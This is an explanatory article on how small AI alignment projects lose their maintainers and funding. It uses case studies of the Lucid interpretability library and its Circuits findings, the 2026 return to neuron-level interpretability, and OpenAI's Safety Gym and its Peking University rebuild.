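# Orphaned findings and unmaintained research code from small alignment teams

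## How findings and code come to be left without an owner

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ many alignment researchers. Many of the others work in university groups, at small non-profits or individually on short grants. An annual index called the shallow review sorts the field into research agendas, which are lines of work with similar methods or aims. In the first edition, in 2023, the editors estimated that more than ten agendas each had one or two full-time people.

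An agenda that small depends on particular people staying. If one of them takes another job when the grant runs out, there may be nobody left who knows how to reproduce a published result or repair the code behind it. Stopping the work can be a real loss, but it can also be the right decision, since many research ideas fail and a poor one uses up money that could have funded a better one. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because both cases leave a paper with no sequel and a code repository (the online store of a project's files and their history) with no recent changes.

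Two branches of alignment come up repeatedly below. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Scalable oversight covers methods for judging AI work that people cannot check directly.

### Orphaned, retired and superseded work

Suppose two researchers spend a nine-month grant studying flattery. They find that a small language model agrees with false statements more often when the user mentions having a doctorate, and they publish the result with their code.

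An orphaned finding is a published result that nobody is extending, checking or taking responsibility for, though nobody has shown it to be wrong or pointless. The flattery result becomes orphaned if the first researcher joins a company, the second starts a degree in another subject, and nobody replies to a reader who cannot reproduce the main chart.

Work is retired when people stop it on purpose and say why. Here the pair repeat their test on five larger models, no longer find the effect, and post a note explaining why they are moving on.

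Work is superseded when something newer serves the same purpose. For example, another group publishes a broader test of flattery that includes academic titles as one of forty cues, and everyone who would have used the original test uses the new one instead.

Real projects fit these definitions imperfectly. A team can give a scientific reason for stopping when it had also run out of money. A newer library can also supersede a project's code while the project's finding remains orphaned.

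### What a maintainer does, and why untouched code fails

A maintainer fixes faults in shared software, reviews contributions and publishes new versions. In an ordinary month, the maintainer of a library for inspecting the insides of language models might hear from a user that a function returns wrong numbers for one model. The maintainer then has to reproduce the fault, find the cause, and write both a fix and a test to catch the fault if it comes back. Two strangers might send in code, which the maintainer reads line by line, accepting one piece after changes and declining the other. A company might release a model with a slightly different internal layout, which users want the library to support by the end of the week. The maintainer also has to run tests and write a list of changes for each release. Answering users' questions fills much of the remaining time, and hardly any of this work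 leads to a paper.

Without maintenance, even code that nobody edits usually stops running because the software around it changes, a problem called code rot.

The most common cause of failure is a change in a dependency, which is software that other software needs in order to run. The flattery study's code calls a function in an outside numerical library. Two years later the library's maintainers remove the function, and the study's code halts with an error. Careful researchers guard against this by recording the exact version of each dependency. That keeps the code working for longer, but the old library may need an old version of the programming language, which may not work with the drivers for a current graphics card. A change that raises no error is worse. If a new version of the library rounds or samples differently by default, the code still runs to the end but produces different results.

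Code can also break because of changes to the service that hosts it. Researchers often share demonstrations as notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, on a company's servers. The company decides which software versions to install there. When it drops an old version, every notebook that relied on it can break on the same day, and the researchers have no say in when that happens.

If the flattery study tested a model through a paid online interface and the company later withdraws that model, nobody can rerun the experiment on it, even if the code works perfectly. Models with open weights avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep their numerical parameters.

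Some owners mark the end of a project by archiving its repository, which makes it read-only so that it can't accept fixes. Other people can still copy the code and continue the work under a new name. Users of an archived repository at least know not to wait for fixes, though the owner may not give a reason for archiving it, and many owners stop responding without archiving anything. How close a project is to being abandoned depends partly on its truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. The flattery study has a truck factor of one or two, and software researchers have found figures just as low for many widely used programs.

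### How small projects get their money

Most small alignment projects run on money with an end date. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives to the field, covers most of the main sources, with figures that its compilers describe as often best guesses. The types of funder are these:

- Large foundations, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), make the biggest grants.
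- Wealthy individuals give through bodies such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances.
- Small-grant funds, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, support individuals and new projects.
- Regranting sites, such as Manifund, let individual "regranters" direct a pool of money to projects listed on the site, as the directory *Funding* explains.
- Stipend programmes pay a group of researchers for a fixed period, often a few months.
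- AI companies offer the use of their own products, as in Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which promised up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service.

According to an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 in 226 grants, a mean of roughly $1.8 million. Manifund gave about $6 million in 234 grants, a mean of about $26,000. Coefficient Giving accounted for over 70% of the year's total across the funders in the table, though some money may be counted twice.

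A small grant does not last long. A project's runway, or how long its money will last, is its cash in hand divided by its monthly spending. The 2023 shallow review listed one researcher working on predictions that influence the events they predict, with $33,200 from Manifund. Someone spending $5,000 a month would have less than seven months of runway on that grant, and would have to start looking for the next one well before it ran out.

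The next grant may not arrive in time. Stipend programmes run in annual or semi-annual cycles with short application windows, and by October 2026 many of the windows for the coming winter had already closed, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A bridge grant, a small grant meant to carry a project from one main grant to the next, could cover the gap. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives between $5,000 and $200,000 at a time, could be a source of one. But the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put the fund's staff at about one full-time equivalent, all part-time, and warned of delays while the fund looked for new leadership in 2026.

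Small teams that depend on a few donors also face a risk they cannot manage themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of Coefficient Giving's money depended on two stock-market listings. In October, before Anthropic went public, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how exposed the field's funding was to an 80% fall in the value of the leading AI companies. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving, both had large financial stakes in AI. If so, a crash could hit several apparently separate funders at once, and a team would gain little protection from spreading its applications among them.

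Total giving is growing fast, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Follow-up work is still harder to fund than a first result, probably partly because of how the grants work. The Long-Term Future Fund aims its money at individuals and new projects, and a stipend programme ends when its cohort does. Company credits pay for computing but not for the maintainer's living costs. The benefits of upkeep are also hard to show in an application. A first result gives a funder something new to point to, while a year of good maintenance saves hundreds of strangers an afternoon each. Assessing a request for $15,000 of repairs also takes up scarce staff time that could go to assessing a much larger one.

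An individual has to make a separate case for such costs, which an organisation with a general budget can absorb without asking anybody. However, a published result shows that its authors can do the work, which ought to make their second application stronger than their first. This is reasoning from how the funding is set up, and settling how much harder follow-up is to fund would require funders' data on applications and refusals.

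### The record of what the field has dropped

According to the 2023 shallow review, it was nearly impossible to look up abandoned work, which makes it hard for another team to find that work and decide whether to continue it. The review said the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost nothing to stop it losing ground already gained, and almost no common knowledge of who was doing what, or of what people had abandoned and why. One editor added that the live agendas had changed completely in his five years around the field. The review's own index did little to help, because it included an agenda only if the editors had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it.

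Later editions did better. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* moved agendas without public output that year to a separate list and added a "Graveyard" for those known to be inactive. The graveyard included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the agent foundations group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge. It included almost no reasons for the inactivity. An entry did not always mean that the research had ended. Krueger also appears in the same edition with a laboratory at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and the editors noted that some of the agent foundations researchers were continuing elsewhere.

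Readers' comments on the 2024 edition show how hard it is to tell active agendas from dead ones. The editors had put only the *name* of OpenAI's Superalignment team in the graveyard. A reader replied that the company had dissolved the whole team, and they eventually agreed that the team was gone but others were still pursuing its agenda. Another researcher, listed in 2023 for work on human social instincts, was missing in 2024 although he was still working hard on the subject. The editors restored the entry after he wrote in. If he hadn't noticed, later readers could easily have assumed the work had stopped.

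The consultancy Arb Research produced the newest edition, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and explicitly set out to track things that "didn't pan out". For most of the agendas with no public output, its staff asked the people involved whether the review had missed anything, which is more reliable than assuming that an agenda without publications is dead. They also kept a separate place, outside the graveyard, for groups such as Coordinal Research that had published nothing but were otherwise active. The graveyard still has no reasons for its entries. One reads only "Half of FAIR including JEPA", which refers to Meta's research laboratory and a model design developed there.

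In other ways the record became less informative. Arb Research stopped collating public funding figures, so readers can no longer match an agenda that has gone quiet to the grant that once funded it. Its staff also split some agendas and merged others, which makes it harder to follow a single line of work from year to year. They prioritized papers and blog posts over code repositories, so they could miss a library that has lost its maintainer. They warn that omission is weak evidence about a paper or a researcher. The later editions therefore addressed the 2023 complaint only in part, since they made progress in recording what people had abandoned but very little in explaining why.

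### Five questions for each case

The missing reasons have to come from repository histories, funders' announcements, and the accounts of people who were there. Seven cases have enough of this material to examine closely. Three concern research software, two concern findings, and two concern funding that ran out or never came. The same five questions apply to each case.

1. What was left behind? It may be a finding, a piece of software, a dataset or a half-finished plan, and each of these decays differently.
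2. Who could have carried it on? A project may have had willing users and no money, or money and nobody with the skill.
3. Was there a good reason to stop? A reason that someone wrote down at the time counts for more than one supplied years later, when a forced ending can easily turn into a decision.
4. Who picked it up? A successor may continue the code or the idea without using the old name.
5. What did the gap cost? Months without a working release are easy to count. The research that nobody did in those months is mostly guesswork.

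These seven cases are well documented because the software had enough users to complain, a founder was willing to write about stopping, or a successor had reason to explain what came before. They are therefore not a random sample of abandoned alignment work. An unused project that two people abandoned without saying so leaves almost nothing to study. The cases can show how work loses its owner but not how often this happens, and they probably make rescue look more common than it is.

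## Lucid and the Circuits studies of image models

The oldest of the seven cases concerns Lucid, a software library for visualizing what a neural network responds to, which Google researchers released in 2018. Over the next three years a small group, several of them at OpenAI, used it to study an image classifier neuron by neuron and published the results as a series of articles called Circuits. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls that series the original project of mechanistic interpretability. By the end of 2022, Lucid's notebooks no longer ran on the service they were written for, and its best-known authors had turned to language models.

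### How to draw what a neuron responds to

A neural network for images consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the outputs of the layer before. Nobody assigns a meaning to the neurons in the middle of the network, and a list of their activations is hard to interpret. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, gave "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of a reading that doesn't help even experts. Feature visualization gets round this by producing an image that makes one chosen neuron fire strongly. It works like this:

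1. Choose a neuron. In an image model this usually means a channel, which is a set of copies of one neuron that each look at a different part of the picture. The score to maximise is the channel's average activation.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and calculate, for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. This set of numbers is the gradient.
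4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score. If a(x) is the score for image x, the new image is x + η∇a(x), where ∇a(x) is the gradient and η is the size of the step.
5. Repeat a few hundred times.

This method uses the same calculus as training a network, but it changes the image instead of the network.

Without further constraints, the result is usually a kind of static that strongly activates the neuron but that a person can't recognise as anything. One remedy, called jitter, is to shift the image by a few random pixels before each step. Fine static stops activating the neuron once it is shifted, so only patterns that still activate it after a shift keep growing. Small random rotations and changes of scale help for the same reason. The researcher then maximises the average activation a(T(x)) over many small random transformations T. Other constraints discourage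 sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. In the forum post *Feature visualization in the style of Tensorflow Lucid*, a programmer who rebuilt the method for another framework reported some early success with jitter alone.

The finished picture shows what activates a neuron most, which may differ from what the neuron responds to in an ordinary photograph. Careful researchers therefore compare the picture with real images that activate the neuron weakly, moderately and strongly.

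### What the tools made possible

Lucid grew out of DeepDream, Google's 2015 program for turning photographs into psychedelic pictures. Olah and Satyanarayan announced the library on 6 March 2018, together with an article that used it to explain a neural network's individual decisions. In one example, the network detects a floppy ear, which raises the probability it gives to "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". They also released notebooks that reproduced the article's pictures on Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser. Readers could run them with a click, without installing anything.

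With Lucid, a researcher could visualize a neuron by giving the name of a model and the neuron's number. Visualizing every neuron in a model still took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, so OpenAI did it once and published the results. Its Microscope website, released in 2020, displayed the neurons of eight or nine well-known image models (the announcement gives both numbers). This cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. Each neuron also had its own link, which helped researchers make sure they were discussing the same one when several versions of a model were in circulation.

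The Circuits studies focused on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers designed in 2014. One of their best-known findings concerns a neuron that detects cars, which Microscope labels 4c:447 (channel 447 of layer 4c). It gets part of its input from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237, both in the previous layer.

Each connection between these neurons is a number. A positive number means that activity in the earlier neuron raises activity in the later one, and a negative number means that it lowers it. The wheel detector excites the car detector when the wheels are at the bottom of the car detector's field of view and inhibits it when they are at the top. The window detector does the reverse. The car detector therefore responds to windows above wheels, and a sceptic can check this by reading the numbers that connect the three neurons.

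Other neurons were harder to explain. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. "Zoom In" called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things. It also reported that in the layer after the car detector, the car signal seemed to spread into neurons that mainly detected dogs. To explain this, the paper proposed that a network with more concepts than neurons stores concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons, which it called superposition. If that is right, studying neurons one at a time can't fully explain how a network works.

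### The people, the journal and the notebooks

Lucid's ownership was muddled from early on. The repository was in the GitHub account of TensorFlow, Google's framework for building neural networks, but it was not an official Google product. By 2020 OpenAI staff were helping maintain it. In the project's description, *Lucid*, the maintainers called themselves volunteers who could not offer much technical support, and warned that the research code was not guaranteed to work.

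The group then dispersed. Chris Olah, who had been at Google in 2018 and contributed to Microscope at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic. So did Shan Carter, one of Microscope's three main contributors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows both recruiting for the company's interpretability team. Nick Cammarata was still at OpenAI in 2023, when he started a project on automatically explaining the neurons of language models. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. It is less clear where the other Microscope contributors went, including Ludwig Schubert, who was also one of Lucid's original developers.

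During this period, the group's journal, Distill, closed to new work. It was an online publication for interactive articles, and it had carried both the Circuits series and the earlier articles that Lucid's notebooks reproduced. In a notice of 2 July 2021, drafted by Olah, Cammarata and two others, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. The editors were volunteers who had sometimes spent 50 hours or more improving a single submission, and several had burned out. They had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose, because they no longer thought that a journal's name did much to make institutions take unconventional articles seriously. They considered finding successors but decided against it because they felt protective of their "weird and idiosyncratic vision". Distill is therefore a clear example of retired work, and its editors published their reasons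 at the time. But Lucid's discussion channel was in Distill's chat workspace, so the library's users also had reason to worry about where to get help.

Lucid's technical trouble was that it worked only with TensorFlow 1, and its maintainers never moved the main version to TensorFlow 2. Lucid did not install TensorFlow by default, because doing so could clash with the copy a user already had. The maintainers advised people to use whichever version was already on their machine, but on Colab, Google chose that version. When Colab began to supply TensorFlow 2 by default, Lucid's maintainers told users to add one line at the top of a notebook to switch back to version 1.

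That workaround lasted until 11 August 2022, when Google removed support for TensorFlow 1, according to its *Release notes* for Colab. In the forum thread *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab with tensorflow*, one contributor confirmed that the line no longer worked, and another suggested installing version 1.15 by hand. On 6 December, Google upgraded Colab to Python 3.8, for which TensorFlow's developers had never released a build of version 1.15. Another user, in *installing tensorflow 1 x on google colab december 2022*, reported running an installation command that had previously "worked perfectly" and finding that the oldest version available was now 2.2.0. Google kept the previous environment as a fallback only until mid-December.

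These changes broke the tutorials and the notebooks behind four published articles. Someone could still run them by setting up an old version of Python on their own computer, but they were designed for readers who didn't want to set up anything. Because Colab had dropped the workaround, another programmer later made a copy of Lucid that works with TensorFlow 2, but Lucid's users would have had to find that copy themselves.

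The last change to Lucid's repository came on 6 February 2023, two months after the Python upgrade. Even a one-line edit would count as a change, so real maintenance may have ended earlier. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as archived, with 85 open issues and 656 copies made by other users.

Microscope was less exposed to this kind of failure because visitors could view its pre-made images without running any code. But it depended on OpenAI continuing to host them, and it is unclear whether the site still works. Even with hosting, adding a new model would have been difficult, because OpenAI had made all the images with Lucid.

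### Lucent, the PyTorch port

One replacement for Lucid predates the breakage. In May 2020 Lim Swee Kiat, who is also listed as an author in the Circuits series, began rewriting Lucid for PyTorch, the framework that most researchers now use. He named the new version Lucent and gave credit to Lucid's developers. *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!* records that Tom Lieberum later wrote the documentation and developed Lucent further.

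Lucent is in slightly better condition than Lucid. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent* entry, its repository was still open to contributions in 2025, was last changed on 21 March of that year and had 21 open issues. The developers still label it "pre-alpha", which normally means software too early for general use. The latest packaged release listed on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page is from 1 May 2021, so people who install Lucent in the usual way don't get any later repairs. The documentation describes the project as under active development, although the tutorial page for Lucent is unfinished. One user wrote, in the copy *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*, that the original "seems to be abandoned" and had stopped working with the current libraries on Colab, and made the copy to repair it for students. Lucid, which Lucent replaced, had the same problem with different dependencies.

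Lucent also contained a fault that produced no error message. Gorton wanted to study exactly the model used in the Circuits papers, and so compared Lucent's version of InceptionV1 with the TensorFlow original. The port had introduced small changes to a normalisation layer, which rescales activations relative to their neighbours, and these changes significantly altered the model's behaviour. Gorton corrected them and submitted the correction to Lucent. Anyone who had used the port without making this comparison would have seen plausible pictures of neurons in a slightly different network. Lim had published the port as a volunteer and warned users to expect bugs, so it would be unfair to expect him to have caught everything. But the case shows that rescuing old code can depend heavily on someone checking the new version against the original while both still run.

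### The missing curve detectors

Gorton made that comparison to return to an old puzzle. Some of InceptionV1's neurons detect curves, each responding most strongly to a particular angle. In 2020 and 2021, Cammarata and colleagues tested them with artificial drawings of curves that varied in angle and tightness. These are probably the best understood neurons in the model, but there are some angles that no neuron in the family covers.

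Gorton used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the image model's activations as a combination of simpler parts. It approximates a layer's activations x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where each dᵢ is a learned direction, or pattern across several neurons, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern in the current image, and b is a constant. A penalty during training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few patterns describe any one image. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many patterns as neurons, using five billion activation samples.

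When Gorton repeated the test with artificial curves, some of the patterns matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at several of the missing angles. The network had already been detecting those curves, but it used combinations of neurons that researchers could not recognise by examining one neuron at a time.

The autoencoder also split up a neuron that responded to curves at two very different angles and had been labelled a "double curve" detector in the Circuits work. The split produced two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. Each time, the double pattern weakened and the two single ones strengthened, as one would expect if the leftover was a mistake.

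Gorton described the study as a very early report and chose examples without measuring how common they were. According to an appendix, Gorton had also trained on only one of InceptionV1's parallel branches in two of the layers. Later tests showed that many patterns were spread across branches, so the main experiment would have missed some of them. The curve detectors were among the least spread out, and the tests do not cast doubt on the patterns that Gorton did find.

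This rescue succeeded, but it needed more than the old code. The published Circuits work described its test in enough detail for Gorton to reproduce it, and the original model was still available for comparison. Gorton also thanked Olah for discussions, so at least one of the people who knew the work best could still answer questions about it.

### Did the authors simply choose language models?

The argument that researchers moved on to something more important and lost little along the way is mostly convincing for the research agenda. Olah and others explained the appeal of language models in a 2021 Anthropic paper, which testingthewaters (2026) quotes at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Companies were putting these models to wide use, and people kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities in them years after training. Reverse engineering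 the models might explain such problems and help anticipate new ones. Reverse engineering an image classifier from 2014 offered much less of this benefit.

There was also a scientific reason for the departure. According to Gorton, the Circuits researchers already recognised polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle at the time. Research on superposition in language models led to the sparse autoencoders that Gorton later applied to InceptionV1, so the image work eventually benefited from the departure.

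The Circuits researchers stopped needing Lucid because they decided to study language models, but that doesn't explain why nobody else took it over. Hundreds of people had copied the repository, and at least two had the skill to adapt it to newer frameworks. Distill's editors wrote down why they would not hand the journal to somebody else, whereas Lucid's maintainers warned users about its limits but did not explain why it ended. Lucent has partly replaced Lucid, since it does most of the same things for people who can get it to run. Language model researchers had different needs and later settled on TransformerLens as their standard tool. For anyone following the original notebooks, Lucid was orphaned well before GitHub marked it read-only.

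It's hard to say how much a paid maintainer would have achieved. A maintainer could have kept the notebooks working for longer by moving the library to TensorFlow 2, as an outsider did. But we can only guess whether many more people would then have studied image models, because researchers had good reasons to prefer language models, and a working library would not have changed those reasons.

A more serious loss may have been that old findings were no longer checked. When the authors moved on, they kept using the idea of superposition, and part of the evidence for it was the circuit in which the car signal spread into dog neurons. In October 2026, one of the two people who had found that circuit said they had misread it.

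### The return to single neurons in 2026

The return began earlier that year, when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on language models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons gave an equally sparse description of what a model was doing, meaning an explanation needed no more parts. They then traced circuits using neurons, without training a second network.

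The larger challenge to the earlier view came in October, when Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisited InceptionV1. The original model's last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with newer design features that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, rather than the neurons combining unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for cars in general where a larger model had several for particular kinds of car.

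Cammarata now thinks the car circuit showed ordinary generalisation. He and Olah had assumed the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but he says no later neuron reads that combination. The car circuit was also the only one of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of nobody who has published a second.

Cammarata then turned to Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its two poles. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. His 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure, though it studied an older model with weaker tools. He explains much of the apparent mixing as neurons expanding into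 related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job, since a broad enough definition of "related" would make almost any neuron's activations seem to belong together.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), relies less on such judgements. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of another Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given only a written description of a neuron, an AI judge could also distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely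 polysemantic.

Anthropic published its own study on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron contributes to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had asked what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, shows why the difference matters. It fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. The two questions are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic. But in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John.

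Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron that contributes several concepts across a large body of text, but only one at a time, would pass Shone and Dunlap's test and might fail Cammarata's.

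They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons as safety tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

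*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) continues the debate by applying the switching-off test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each word or word fragment was about twenty times as high. A researcher trying to understand a large model completely would therefore have more to explain, even if each neuron were easy to understand. This is a good objection to the idea that larger models are simpler to study, but the study doesn't test whether each neuron has only one job.

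Neither Cammarata nor Shone and Dunlap appear to have built on Lucid's code. Lucid draws images, so it would have been little use to Shone and Dunlap, who worked entirely on language models. Cammarata returned to the old model design and question, but he trained new networks and credits newer tools for much of what he could see. The parts of the earlier work he could still use were the written articles, the published design of InceptionV1, and his own memory of how he and Olah had interpreted the circuit.

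Olah and Carter took the original ambition of understanding a whole network to Anthropic, where it has since become less of a priority. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from fully reverse engineering models to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because of a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by current models. Cammarata describes his retrained InceptionV1 as the first network of any real size that he feels he mostly understands.

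If he is right about the car circuit, the field relied for six years on an example that nobody had properly rechecked. Better upkeep of Lucid might have made a recheck more likely, since the circuit was in a public model. But a broken notebook was probably not the main obstacle, because Lucid still worked on Colab for more than two years after the circuit was published, and nobody corrected the misreading in that time.

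## Safety Gym and the team that rebuilt it

Lucid was archived, and its port stayed small. OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing whether a learning robot stays within safety limits, also went unmaintained, but a group at Peking University that hadn't worked on the original rebuilt it. Researchers still test new methods on the rebuilt version.

### What Safety Gym tested

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high one. In OpenAI's launch post, *Safety Gym* (2019), Joshua Achiam, Alex Ray and Dario Amodei warned that a factory robot arm moving at random early in training could hit somebody nearby. They wanted agents that stay safe even while learning, a problem known as safe exploration.

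In Safety Gym, a simulated robot moved through a cluttered space. Researchers could choose from three robots: Point, which turned and drove forwards or backwards; Car, which had to coordinate two wheels; and the four-legged Doggo. They could have each one reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The clutter included hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. When the robot ran into something forbidden, the software recorded a cost separately from the reward.

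The agent's problem is then to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. In the notation of Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, slightly simplified, it is to

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

where J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] and Cᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(t)], with both sums starting at t = 0.

- π is the policy, the rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation.
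- r(t) is the reward at time step t, and cᵢ(t) is the cost of type i at that step.
- m is the number of types of cost, and bᵢ is the limit on type i.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards and costs count for less.
- E is the average over everything random in the policy and the simulation.

The limit applies to the average cost across runs, so with the usual limit of 25 per run, an agent could have a cost of 50 in one run and none in the next and still pass. Some researchers want a stricter limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a new training method, sets it at zero.

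A simpler approach would be to subtract a fixed fine from the reward for every collision. OpenAI used a self-driving car to explain why this can fail. Suppose the car earns $10 for each trip and pays $15 for each collision. Careful driving completes four trips an hour without a collision and earns $40. Reckless driving completes six trips with one collision and earns $45, so the agent learns to drive recklessly. Any fine above $20 would correct this, but if the pay per trip doubled, the fine would have to exceed $40. To set the fine, the designer has to guess in advance how much the agent can gain by driving recklessly.

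In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the penalty for collisions. In the standard technique, the Lagrangian method, an agent with one type of cost maximises J(π) − λC(π), where J(π) is the expected reward, C(π) is the expected cost and λ is the current penalty per unit of cost. After each round of training, λ changes to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − b)), where η is a step size and b is the cost limit. The penalty therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

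In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a Point robot to reach goals at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. With the same fixed penalty at every level, the final cost was about 10 at the easiest level, 50 at the middle one and 88 at the hardest, so the penalty was stricter than necessary at the easiest level and too weak at the other two. An adjustable penalty kept the cost under 25 at all three levels, but the robot earned much less reward at the harder two.

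### How OpenAI left the code

In the launch post, OpenAI listed open problems and invited readers to apply for jobs working on them. On the project's page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym*, OpenAI gives the status as "Archive" and tells users to expect no updates. It gives no reason, so this isn't retired work in the sense used here. The team may have lost interest in the tasks, or it may never have planned to maintain the code after the paper was out.

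Safety Gym's dependencies caused more trouble than the notice did. Its simulation runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move and collide, which it accesses through mujoco-py, another OpenAI package. Updates and support for mujoco-py stopped after 2021, according to Ji and colleagues, and installing it required particular versions of a compiler. According to its page, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *mujoco-py*, the package is deprecated and does not support any version of MuJoCo after 2.1.0, and new users should use MuJoCo's official Python interface.

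OpenAI didn't make the mujoco-py repository read-only until May 2026, more than four years after support ended. Ecosyste.ms listed it as open on 10 May and archived on 30 May, with 427 open issues. Two months earlier, the site had counted 46,797 downloads in a month. Automated systems probably account for many of those, but a lot of old research code evidently still depends on the package.

Safety Gym also relied on Gym, OpenAI's standard interface between agents and tasks. According to its documentation, Gym has not been maintained since 2022, and users should switch to a replacement, Gymnasium. By the end of 2022, an unchanged copy of Safety Gym therefore needed two packages that no longer had active maintainers. Safety Gym's open licence allowed anyone to repair it.

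### What the Peking University group changed

The group, which publishes its code as PKU-Alignment, opened its repository in January 2023 and presented the work at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that year. In a footnote to the paper, Ji and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to attack Safety Gym and credited it as their inspiration.

| | Safety Gym (2019) | Safety-Gymnasium (2023) |
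|---|---|---|
| Physics | MuJoCo through mujoco-py | MuJoCo directly |
| Interface | Gym, with the cost among the extra information | Gymnasium, with the cost as a separate output |
| Navigation robots | Point, Car, Doggo | the same three, plus Racecar and Ant |
| Tasks | Goal, Button, Push | the same three, plus Circle, Run, Velocity and others |
| Training algorithms supplied | 5 | 16 |

In the Velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost for breaking a speed limit. Other additions involve several robots at once, or a robot with only camera images as input. The group also fixed faults users had reported in Safety Gym and reduced installation to a single command. Two Chinese government research programmes funded the work, unlike the PyTorch port of Lucid, which was a spare-time project.

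### Whether old and new scores can be compared

Results from Safety Gym and the rebuilt version can't be compared directly, even on tasks with the same name. Ji and colleagues changed the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking too much. The repair was sensible, but the same policy will now move the robots differently. The bug fixes and the newer physics engine may change results further.

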